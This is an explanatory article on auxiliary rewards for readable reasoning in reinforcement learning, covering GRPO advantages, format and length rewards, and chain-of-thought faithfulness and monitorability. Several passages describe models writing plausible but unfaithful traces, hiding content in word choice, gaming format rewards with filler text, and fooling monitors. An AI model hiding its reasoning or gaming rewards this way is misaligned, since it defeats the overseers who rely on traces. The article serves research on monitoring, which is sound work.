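# Rewarding readable reasoning in reinforcement learning: format, length, keyword and LLM-judge rewards compared

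## What does it mean to reward a model for readable reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run to thousands of words on a hard problem. Developers build these models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes text like the high-scoring attempts more likely.

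In standard reinforcement learning for reasoning models, the reward depends on the final answer. This works well for getting answers right, but it doesn't directly reward reasoning that a person can follow. Readable reasoning can help a student learn the method or an engineer find the step that went wrong, and AI companies run automated monitors over reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour. So some developers also reward the reasoning text itself for its layout, length, wording, or rating from another language model.

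A reward for readable reasoning can make the text easier to follow without making it reflect more accurately how the model reached its answer. These two properties are easy to confuse.

### How a reward changes a model

During training, the model produces several complete responses, called rollouts, to each prompt. An outcome reward depends only on a rollout's final answer, and is typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A program can often check the answer by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. Training on such a reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model. Earlier methods used a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which response people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a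 checking program, and also tried using both together. On grade-school maths problems, the program alone did better than the combination, and the reward model's scores seemed mainly to add noise.

RLVR doesn't score the reasoning trace, but it still shapes it, because training reinforces whatever trace came before a correct answer along with the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the trace to the network's internal activations, which training also optimizes only through their effect on the result. They see an opportunity in this, since training puts little pressure on an ungraded trace to look good. They also warn that rewarding a trace for being short or following a certain style might make it a less faithful record, though they allow that some supervision of this kind could make models reason more safely.

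A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy question nearly every rollout earns it. Training needs to know how much better a rollout did than one would expect on that question, and this difference is its advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a separate network to estimate the expected score, usually one about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same question and uses their average as the yardstick. If rollout *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

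*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a rollout's tokens (words and word fragments) more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep training stable, a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing the model, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question.

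In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if a rollout scores well because of a tidy closing paragraph, the update also reinforces the untidy trace before it. The advantage also depends entirely on score differences within the group. When most rollouts get the same score, their advantages shrink toward zero and the model learns almost nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this happens even when most of those rollouts are wrong.

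### Trace, explanation and answer

A response can contain an answer, a reasoning trace and an explanation. The answer is the part a checker extracts, such as a number in a box or a block of code. The reasoning trace is what the model writes while working toward the answer. The explanation is text addressed to the reader that justifies the answer. Sometimes the trace also has to serve as the explanation, but many systems produce a separate one, and the user may never see the trace.

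*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes the network's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. Information can be lost at each step. A summary may remove hedging and backtracking that would have shown the reader how uncertain the reasoning was, and an explanation may be written more to be clear or persuasive than to be accurate. Evidence that a reward improved the explanation therefore doesn't show whether it improved the trace.

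*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes five rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Different rewards apply to different text.

| Reward | Text it scores | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answer | Match with a known answer, or results on test cases |
| Format | Markers around the trace | Reasoning sits inside the required tags |
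| Language consistency | Reasoning trace | Share of words in the target language |
| Helpfulness | Final summary only | Rating from a trained preference model |
| Harmlessness | Trace and summary together | Rating from a trained safety model |

Only the language reward targets the trace's readability. DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward only to the summary to interfere less with the reasoning. This separation is partial, because GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole rollout, including the trace. Korbak and colleagues also point out that the same network weights produce both the trace and the summary, so pressure on one can change the other.

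### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check a trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0, for gibberish or text in a language other than the prompt's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. The score is for a reader with the same language skills as the person who asked the question. It doesn't measure the quality of the thinking, so a confused trace, or one that follows wrong paths before finding the right one, can still score 4 if a person can follow it.

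Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects what led the model to its answer. Under Li and colleagues' demanding standard, the network's activations must encode the content of a reasoning step, and that encoding must help cause the output. Researchers cannot yet translate a network's computation into a line of reasoning, so they cannot fully check whether a trace meets this standard. They rely on indirect tests, in which they plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the trace mentions using it, or alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

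A reasoning trace can be clearly written and still be unfaithful, in more than one way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a model that settles on an answer early and then writes a plausible justification for it. A model may also need the extra computation that writing a trace allows, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or it may hide content in its choice and order of words, where no ordinary reader would find it.

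A trace can be written in ordinary language and still be unfaithful. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical example in which models chose among several thyroid diagnoses based on patient records, with and without a given attribute such as the patient's sex. Suppose a model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50% of rollouts when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% when it does not. Then the attribute influenced at least a fifth of the correct responses in the first condition, since (50 − 40) / 50 = 0.2. In the actual experiment, the figure for patient sex was at least 19%, and the traces almost never mentioned its influence.

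It would be natural to suspect that the model knew the diagnosis all along and wrote the trace for show. Bürger and colleagues ruled this out by counting only cases where the model, answering without a trace, gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time. The model needed the trace, and the trace still left out something that moved the answer. (The method shows this for a set of responses. It cannot tell which individual trace is the guilty one.)

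A trace can also be faithful but unreadable to the user. Suppose a user who knows no Chinese asks an arithmetic question in English, and the model works it out in Chinese. The model uses every line, so changing a carried digit in the middle changes the final answer. Emmons and colleagues would give this trace 0 for legibility. On their separate scale for coverage, which measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, it could score a full 4 once translated. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes similar mismatches, and separately measures how much an answer depends on its trace and whether the trace alone lets an outside verifier find the answer.

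Bürger and colleagues, following earlier work by Guan and colleagues, define monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an ...". The property might be why the model gave an answer, what steps it took, or whether its output is dangerous. Monitorability therefore depends on both the monitor and the property. A trace can be good enough for a monitor to catch a model cheating on coding tests, but useless for noticing that the model favours one sex in a diagnosis.

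Neither faithfulness nor monitorability in a reasoning trace guarantees the other. Li and colleagues tested both directions. In one study, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. When they suppressed an internal signal associated with spotting a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the computation. But a jury of three language models graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, even though it had the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. Always guessing the most common grade would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury accepted the model's plausible but false claim that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. No overflow would occur, because the functions that measure and copy the string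 all stop at the same null character.

In another study, a monitor identified which answers a planted hint had changed, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did just as well. The monitor's success is therefore not evidence that the reasoning traces were faithful, or even that the monitor needed them.

The distinction now matters in practice for developers. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI disclosed a substantial drop in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models even though its traces remained legible. If that is right, a reward for legibility alone would have corrected little in Argon.

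### Adding a second reward

An auxiliary reward is any reward added to the outcome reward, and several kinds aim to make reasoning readable. A format reward goes to outputs that follow a rule about layout or language, such as putting the reasoning inside required tags. A length reward or penalty depends on how long the trace is. A keyword reward goes to outputs that contain expected words or share wording with a reference text. An embedding reward compares numerical representations of the output and the reference text, so a paraphrase can also score. An LLM-judge reward is based on another language model's rating of the text. All of these measure a stand-in for readability, so they leave room for reward hacking, in which the model raises the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted.

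The simplest way to combine the two is to add them:

*R* = *R*_outcome + *w* × *R*_aux

The weight *w* is meant to reflect how much the developer values the auxiliary reward. Whether it does depends on how GRPO processes the summed reward.

For example, a model might produce four rollouts for one question, two correct and two wrong. In each pair, one rollout has a good explanation (score 0.9) and the other has a mediocre one (0.5). In this example, *w* is 0.5.

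| Rollout | Correctness | Explanation score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | +1.18 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.78 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.78 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.18 |

The mean total is 0.85 and the standard deviation about 0.51, so rollout A gets (1.45 − 0.85) / 0.51, or about +1.18. This looks like what a developer would want. Correctness decides whether a rollout gains or loses, and the explanation score adjusts the amount. The wrong answers keep a negative advantage, though the well-explained one gets off more lightly. (With a much larger weight the order would break down. Once *w* exceeds 2.5, the well-explained wrong answer in C has a higher total than the correct answer in B.)

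Now suppose the model has improved at this kind of question and all four rollouts are correct, with the same explanation scores as before. The totals are 1.45, 1.25, 1.45 and 1.25. Their mean is 1.35 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Because every answer is correct, only the explanation scores create differences in advantage. These advantages are as large as those that correctness alone would give in a group with two right answers and two wrong ones.

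Turning the weight down does not help. With *w* = 0.001 the totals become 1.0009 and 1.0005, which differ from their mean by 0.0002. The standard deviation is also 0.0002, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. In general, when all answers are correct, a rollout with explanation score *s*ᵢ gets

*A*ᵢ = *w*(*s*ᵢ − mean of *s*) / (*w* × standard deviation of *s*)

and *w* cancels. The size of the gap between explanations cancels too, when half the rollouts have one score and half another. Scores of 0.71 and 0.70 would produce the same +1 and −1 as 0.9 and 0.5, which is awkward for LLM judges whose ratings barely vary. All of this holds equally for a group in which every answer is wrong.

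Many implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. If *w* is so small that the spread in rewards is no larger than this constant, the advantages do shrink. The calculation above divides by the number of rollouts to get the standard deviation. Dividing by one fewer, as some papers do, would change ±1 to about ±0.87 but would not make the advantages depend on *w*.

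The result depends on how much each reward component varies within the group. In the mixed group, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the weighted explanation score only 0.1, so correctness dominates. In the all-correct group, the standard deviation of correctness is zero. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper about training a model to turn music into programs, makes the general point that when normalization comes after the sum, the component that varies most can dominate, even if the weights were meant to give the others real influence.

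One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as some variants of GRPO do. In the all-correct group, the advantages would then be ±0.1 at *w* = 0.5 but only ±0.0002 at *w* = 0.001, so the weight again determines their size. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GDPO* while training a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With this change, 0% of the model's outputs followed the format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

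The paper's own remedy is to normalize each reward separately within the group, then apply the weights and add the results. For the four rollouts in the table, this gives +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. In the all-correct group it gives +0.5 and −0.5, so the weight still affects the result. A final rescaling over the whole training batch keeps the values in a stable range. In the same tool-calling task, the method raised format compliance to 81% and improved accuracy somewhat.

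### Gating

A gated reward adds the auxiliary part only if the main reward passes a threshold, which usually means the answer must be correct. In the example, A and B keep their totals of 1.45 and 1.25, while C and D fall to 0 because their answers are wrong. The advantages become about +1.14, +0.85, −0.99 and −0.99. If all four answers are wrong, every total is 0 and the group has no effect on training, whereas the additive reward would have trained the model to explain its wrong answers well.

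Liu and colleagues compared the two designs on competition maths. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correctness and another for keeping each response under 4,000 tokens. When the rewards were simply added, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely affected behaviour. Under GRPO, the share of overlong responses to problems from the AIME, a hard American school contest, changed by less than half a percentage point at those weights and clearly rose only at 0.25. The cancelling of *w* cannot be the full explanation, because their own method preserves the weight and was nearly as insensitive. Their explanation is that writing less is much easier than solving more problems, so the model learns to do that first. In a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness dipped.

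With the gate in place, the weight behaved as a developer would expect, and lowering it steadily produced more long responses. AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under the paper's own method. However, control of length loosened, and overlong responses under GRPO rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Length is a cruder target than the quality of an explanation, but models seem likely to favor the auxiliary reward in the same way wherever it is easier to earn than a correct answer.

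A gate checks only the answer, so a lucky guess passes as easily as a sound derivation. It also provides no training in clear explanation on problems the model cannot yet solve, which may be where a reader most needs one. When every rollout in a group is correct, they all pass the gate and the totals are the same as under plain addition, so with ordinary GRPO the explanation score again supplies the entire signal.

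## Does rewarding correct answers alone produce readable reasoning?

Rewarding only correct answers sometimes produces readable reasoning, but not reliably. In some experiments, the model's reasoning became clearer and easier to check as training went on. In others, it became vague or stopped affecting the answer. The result depends largely on how the model wrote before reinforcement learning and on whether the task needs written reasoning. An auxiliary reward is worth adding only if it improves on these mixed results.

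### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built just before R1. DeepSeek trained a base model, which had learned only to predict text, with reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* says this was deliberate, because human reasoning patterns might have limited what the model could discover. DeepSeek gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning inside the required tags, but did not reward the content of the reasoning.

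Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the traces grew much longer. They were also hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek attributes the switching to the base model's training text, which was largely in those two languages. The summary after each trace gave only the final answer, so it didn't help readers follow the reasoning.

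Before starting reinforcement learning on R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on examples of readable reasoning. To make these examples, it sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek warns that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should, because the style mostly reflects the company's design choices.

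When DeepSeek fine-tuned a smaller model on the same rewritten data, the model's language consistency gradually declined during reinforcement learning unless a separate reward maintained it.

### Measuring illegible traces

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used GPT-4o to grade the legibility of reasoning traces from 14 reasoning models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters in their traces, then returned to fluent prose in the final response. Claude models' traces were noticeably more legible. Harder questions produced less legible traces, and so did larger models within the same family of training methods.

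Jose tested whether the unreadable text contributed to the model's answers by cutting traces off at a legibility threshold and having the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, so something after the cut helped. It may have been the unreadable text, but the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later and gave the model less text in which to compute. The experiment also did not compare illegible traces with legible ones of the same length, a comparison a developer would want before deciding to reward legibility.

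A more basic problem with the R1 results is that they depend on which company hosts the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code, changing only the host, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No trace scored above 5, whereas a fifth of the original ones had scored 7 or more. On the questions where the original traces had been least legible, R1's error rate also fell, from 78% to 48%. The most likely explanation is that the first host had set the model up badly, and that much of the gibberish came from this fault rather than from R1's training.

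Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still thought the illegible text might have helped the models somewhat, even if clearer text would have helped more. In a separate analysis of 100 samples for each of 100 questions, Jose had found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness.

The grader was also imperfect. In the rerun, GPT-4o gave one trace a lower score partly because readers unfamiliar with its chemical notation might be confused, although the question was about chemistry. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* likewise reports trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and describes limits to using language models to detect it.

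Even a sound survey of released models would not settle whether rewarding correct answers alone produces readable reasoning, because few of them were trained that way. R1, for example, was also trained on rewritten examples and with a language reward. According to participants in a forum discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, Anthropic trained directly on reasoning traces until Claude 4.5, and later models learned from the traces of earlier ones. If so, Claude's clear traces are weak evidence of what rewarding correct answers does by itself.

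The same discussion also covers o3, an OpenAI model whose traces contained strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One participant, who had worked on a study of o3's traces, argued that outcome-based training gradually changes what a model's words mean, but that the repetitive strings came mostly from later safety training. Another replied that o3 was the outlier, since models from many other companies write something much closer to ordinary English. Outsiders rarely know what training those models' traces received, so examples from them seem unlikely to settle the argument, and controlled training runs are more informative.

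### Does the model use its trace, and can a reader?

Yu and colleagues ran such experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that could follow instructions but had no special training to reason before answering. They trained it with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems with automatic answer checkers, and measured two properties of its traces before and after training.

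Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how far the answer changes when the trace is cut short. The researchers keep only the first *k* tokens of a trace that is *T* tokens long, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability *p*ₖ of the answer it originally gave. They compare this with *p*_T, the probability after the full trace, and average over every cut point:

CIR = (1/*T*) × Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

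Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are the same. Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full trace. If its probability was also 0.9 at every earlier cut, the importance is 0, and the trace made no difference. If it was 0.1 at the first three of four cuts and 0.9 at the last, each of the first three comparisons gives 0.53 (using base-2 logarithms) and the last gives 0, so the importance is about 0.40.

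Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace is enough to work out the answer without the original question. The researchers delete the stated answer from the trace and give the rest to a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which works out an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Importance partly measures faithfulness, and sufficiency partly measures legibility. High importance shows that the answer depends on the text, but the text may still not describe the computation. Sufficiency is a lenient test because a trace can skip steps and still lead the verifier to the same answer twice, and the formula does not require that answer to be correct. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones.

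After training, importance had fallen in 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency in 17. Each measure held steady or rose in the remaining tasks, so outcome rewards don't always damage reasoning. But 18 tasks ended with importance below 0.1, which means the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote the trace. Both measures rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell in 63% of the other tasks.

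In a geometry task where both measures rose, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines met. In a task about rotating, mirroring and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan or a partial restatement of the instructions, without the intermediate grids a reader would need to check the work.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn many of these tasks without written reasoning, so they trained further models in the same way but made them answer immediately. In tasks where importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, the models that skipped reasoning did about as well as those that reasoned, averaging roughly 5 percentage points higher. In tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the models that reasoned finished 18 points ahead. When a trace contributes nothing to the answer,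 rewarding correct answers does little to shape what the trace contains.

### The starting point matters

Tasks that began with high importance or sufficiency tended to end that way too. The correlation between starting and final values was 0.40 for importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. This suggests that reinforcement learning partly preserves a model's existing habits, so better habits at the start should lead to better traces at the end.

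Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to explain its solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on a few of these explanations, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it with the usual outcome reward.

| Expert traces before RL | Importance after RL | Sufficiency after RL |
|---|---|---|
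| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Fine-tuning on two expert traces made a visible difference. Both measures kept rising during the reinforcement learning that followed, so fine-tuning accounts for only part of the improvement. The outcome reward had earlier left the traces nearly useless, but it now improved them. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50 to 63% with the larger sets. The model learned a way to solve the problems from the expert traces, as well as a way to write, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that clear writing makes a model more capable.

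*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a study of chess, found that fine-tuning a model to name the best move directly prepared it well for reinforcement learning and gave the strongest play, but its reasoning then became inconsistent with the moves it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves led to comparable play, with reasoning that matched the moves. Fine-tuning on a few good examples before reinforcement learning may therefore be an easier way for developers to get readable reasoning than adding a new reward.

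### Can a weaker model follow the trace?

Yu and colleagues used a fairly capable verifier, but in practice the reader is often weaker than the model, because companies want cheap monitors and people may know less about the subject than the model does. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how well traces serve such readers. They gave a small model the opening of a stronger model's trace, let it continue, and checked its answer, then repeated this with longer and longer openings.

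A trace's transfer utility is the small model's average accuracy over all these openings. If the model answers correctly 20% of the time near the start, 40% in the middle and 90% at the end, the transfer utility is 50%. A trace could score well just because its first line contains the answer, so a second measure tracks whether the small model's accuracy rises steadily or all at once. The researchers also recalculated the scores using only openings that did not yet contain the answer, and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

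One study compared 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles, using more than 84,000 traces. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of questions correctly but came 11th for transfer utility. Across all the models, higher accuracy went with somewhat lower transfer utility (correlation −0.39). But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, came first and third for transfer utility. Both write long traces, and longer traces generally helped the small models more.

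In mathematics, transfer utility also predicted how well small monitors could tell right traces from wrong ones. When the researchers planted errors in maths traces, a model's transfer utility had a correlation of 0.90 with one small monitor's precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong. On the science questions, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for trace length. They attribute this to small monitors being able to recheck arithmetic but not scientific facts they never learned.

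These results show that an accurate model can write reasoning that others find hard to follow, but they don't establish that rewarding correct answers caused this. The 12 models differ in size, data and training, and nobody measured them before reinforcement learning. The readers were all language models, and people may find different traces helpful.

### Right answers from wrong derivations

Training with an outcome reward assumes that reasoning which leads to a correct answer is worth reinforcing. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested how far this assumption holds using iGSM, a generator of artificial school maths problems. A problem might state how many organs of each type a manatee has and how many manatees live in a salt marsh, then ask for the total number of organs in the marsh. The generator records which quantities each step should use,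 so a program can check the logic of every step as well as the arithmetic.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on valid traces, without any reinforcement learning. On 15-operation problems, the hardest in training, only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. On 23-operation problems, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). In just over half of those 750 traces, a reader could find no error without going back to the problem. Nearly all of these used a wrong quantity in some step, which can be harmless when two quantities have the same value. If there are 21 manatees in the marsh and each has 21 salivary glands, a step that uses the wrong 21 still gets the right number.

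The models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to large reasoning models. But other conditions favored valid traces, since the training traces were perfect and the models had no incentive to conceal anything. An outcome reward would have given all 750 invalid traces the full reward.

The same study is also relevant to Jose's truncation experiment, because it shows that unreadable text can be useful. The researchers trained another model on traces in which they had scrambled the words and numbers in roughly the first 30% of sentences. The model learned to write a scrambled block followed by normal sentences. It answered 75% of 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 25% for a model trained to write no trace. Jumbled text may therefore be able to carry part of a calculation.

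Reinforcement learning can improve individual reasoning steps without making the whole solution valid. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* reports an experiment with a very small Qwen model trained with GRPO on grade-school maths. After training, the steps contained fewer errors and were more consistent with one another, especially on problems that the model had newly learned to solve. The steps still did not necessarily form a valid solution, though the reasoning would look better to someone skimming it.

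### The case for a free gift

Other researchers had noticed that traces often become easier to monitor early in RLVR, although nothing rewards this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied the effect in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained two small models on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and mixtures of these, rewarding only task accuracy and format. Both models had already learned to write long reasoning traces.

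Most of the tests used planted hints. Another language model, the monitor, read the trace and judged whether a hint had affected the answer. The monitor's score is the share of affected cases it catches multiplied by the share of unaffected cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 70% scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none.

Averaged over the two models, the score rose within the first 300 training steps for every kind of training data. The gains ranged from 0.06 for science to 0.17 for instruction following, where the model must satisfy explicit constraints in a request. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used each run's best point in that period, which tends to look good partly by luck. Later training added less, and with mathematics alone the score fell by 0.04.

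Monitorability depended heavily on the choice of training problems. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly reduced its monitorability on science questions and clearly reduced it on code. Mixtures that included instruction following did best. Although the method never scores the trace, adding a final stage of instruction following after training on the other subjects raised the peak score substantially, from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model.

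Accuracy and monitorability sometimes rose together and sometimes moved in opposite directions, depending on the model and subject, so greater capability alone does not explain the gain in monitorability. Xiong and colleagues found a closer link with how varied the model's responses were. Reinforcement learning concentrates a model on fewer ways of responding, which may make its reasoning easier for a monitor to read. This would also explain why training on hard problems helped much less, since the model seldom found a correct answer to reinforce. The smaller model's monitorability score averaged 0.39 after training on easy maths problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones.

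As monitorability rose, the models attended more to the prompt when writing both the trace and the answer, but they tended to attend less to the trace when writing the answer. Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that relies more on the prompt may mention the hint more often without relying more on its own reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

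Another test of the improvement changed the conclusion at the end of a trace to see whether the answer changed with it. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that scored well on the hint tests mostly did well on this test too, which suggests that the improvement was real. In the smaller model, the results of the two tests matched on mathematics but less consistently elsewhere.

### Why the results differ

Differences in the starting models can reconcile the findings of Yu and colleagues with those of Xiong and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues started with models that already wrote long, organised traces, while most of Yu and colleagues' experiments started with a model that did not. When Yu and colleagues supplied a few good traces first, outcome rewards improved the reasoning in their experiments too.

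The tasks also differ. Many of the ReasoningGym tasks could be learned without a written trace, so the trace could decay without lowering the reward. A model has more use for its trace on a hard maths problem. Xiong and colleagues also excluded any test in which the planted change altered the model's behaviour less than 5% of the time, so their scores cover only cases with an influence to detect.

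Finally, the studies measured different things. The hint test checks whether a trace mentions a planted hint, while causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the trace. A trace that mentions the hint helps a monitor and would score well on the hint test, but its causal importance would be close to zero if the model's answer was already fixed before the trace began. A trace containing necessary calculations could have high causal importance and still fail the hint test because it never mentioned the hint.

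## What do format rewards change?

An outcome reward only partly determines the layout and language of a reasoning trace, and a format reward is a simple way to control both. It makes the output easier for a program to split into reasoning and answer, and it can keep the trace in one language. But it does little to make the reasoning clearer, because a program can check that a tag is in the right place without evaluating the text after it.

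### How a program checks format

*Magistral* (2025) describes the format rules Mistral used to train its first reasoning models. A response must start with a tag that opens the reasoning and contain exactly one pair of opening and closing tags. After the closing tag, a maths response must give its final answer in a box, and a code response must include a code block labelled with its programming language. A program can check all of these rules by matching strings.

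A model could satisfy such a rule by writing almost nothing between the tags. To prevent this, *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) requires at least 100 characters of reasoning. A short rule for maths problems that combines these ideas would be:

1. The output starts with an opening tag and contains exactly one opening tag and one closing tag, in that order.
2. There are at least 100 characters of reasoning between the tags.
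3. Exactly one boxed answer follows the closing tag.

An output earns 1 if it meets all three conditions and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question asks how many pencils are in 7 boxes of 12.

| Output | Between the tags | After the closing tag | Format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Each box holds 12 pencils and there are 7 boxes, so the total is 12 × 7. Ten sevens are 70 and two sevens are 14, which makes 84." | 84, in a box | 1 |
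| B | Nothing | 84, in a box | 0 (fails condition 2) |
| C | The same reasoning as A | "There are 84 pencils", without a box | 0 (fails condition 3) |

Output B has correct tags and the right answer but no reasoning. Mistral's published conditions set no minimum length, so B would meet them. Output C is as easy for a person to read as A, but the program cannot find its answer. An output with "let me think" repeated ten times between the tags would earn the full reward, because that fills more than 100 characters.

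### The price of a format error

Developers also have to decide how much weight to give format relative to correctness, and published recipes differ widely. *Language as a Latent Variable* adds 1 for valid format and 1 for a correct answer. Mistral gives 0.1 for passing the format check and another 0.9 for a correct answer, but a response that fails the check gets nothing, and the program doesn't grade its answer. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trains teams of search agents, also sets the whole reward to zero when the format is invalid.

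*FEVO* (2025), a recipe for financial reasoning, penalises a badly formatted response more than a wrong answer. *CAS* (2026), which trains a model to search for information, deducts only 0.2 from the reward for a correct answer if it is badly formatted. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives essentially no credit for format alone on maths problems. The table omits separate reward terms for language and length.

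| Recipe | Correct, format passes | Correct, format fails | Wrong, format passes | Wrong, format fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language as a Latent Variable* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Magistral* | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| *FEVO* | 2 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| *CAS* | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 or 0.1 |
| *Jais 3* (maths) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Mistral and FEVO rules, a well-formatted wrong answer gets a higher reward than a badly formatted right one, because the grading program uses the format to find the answer. Small rewards for well-formatted wrong answers also give a weak model something to learn from before it can solve the problems.

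These credits can matter more than their size suggests, because ordinary GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies them when every answer in the group is wrong. Mistral and the Jais 3 developers leave out this division. Leaving it out stopped Liu and colleagues' model from learning its format, but Mistral's gate may prevent that failure, because a correct answer in the wrong format loses the entire reward.

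### When the model already knows the format

A format reward changes little if the model already follows the format. *STVG-R1* (2026) trained a model to locate objects in videos, with and without a reward for using the required tags, and the training curves were nearly identical. The starting model, Qwen2.5-VL, could already use the tags.

Jais 3 learns to write the closing tag, which separates its reasoning from its answer, during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. (In the model's low-effort mode, the reasoning block is empty by design.) In reinforcement learning, the checking programs read only the text after that tag, so the readability of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward. A maths or code response receives no reward if it reaches the length limit or lacks a single final answer introduced by the required Arabic marker.

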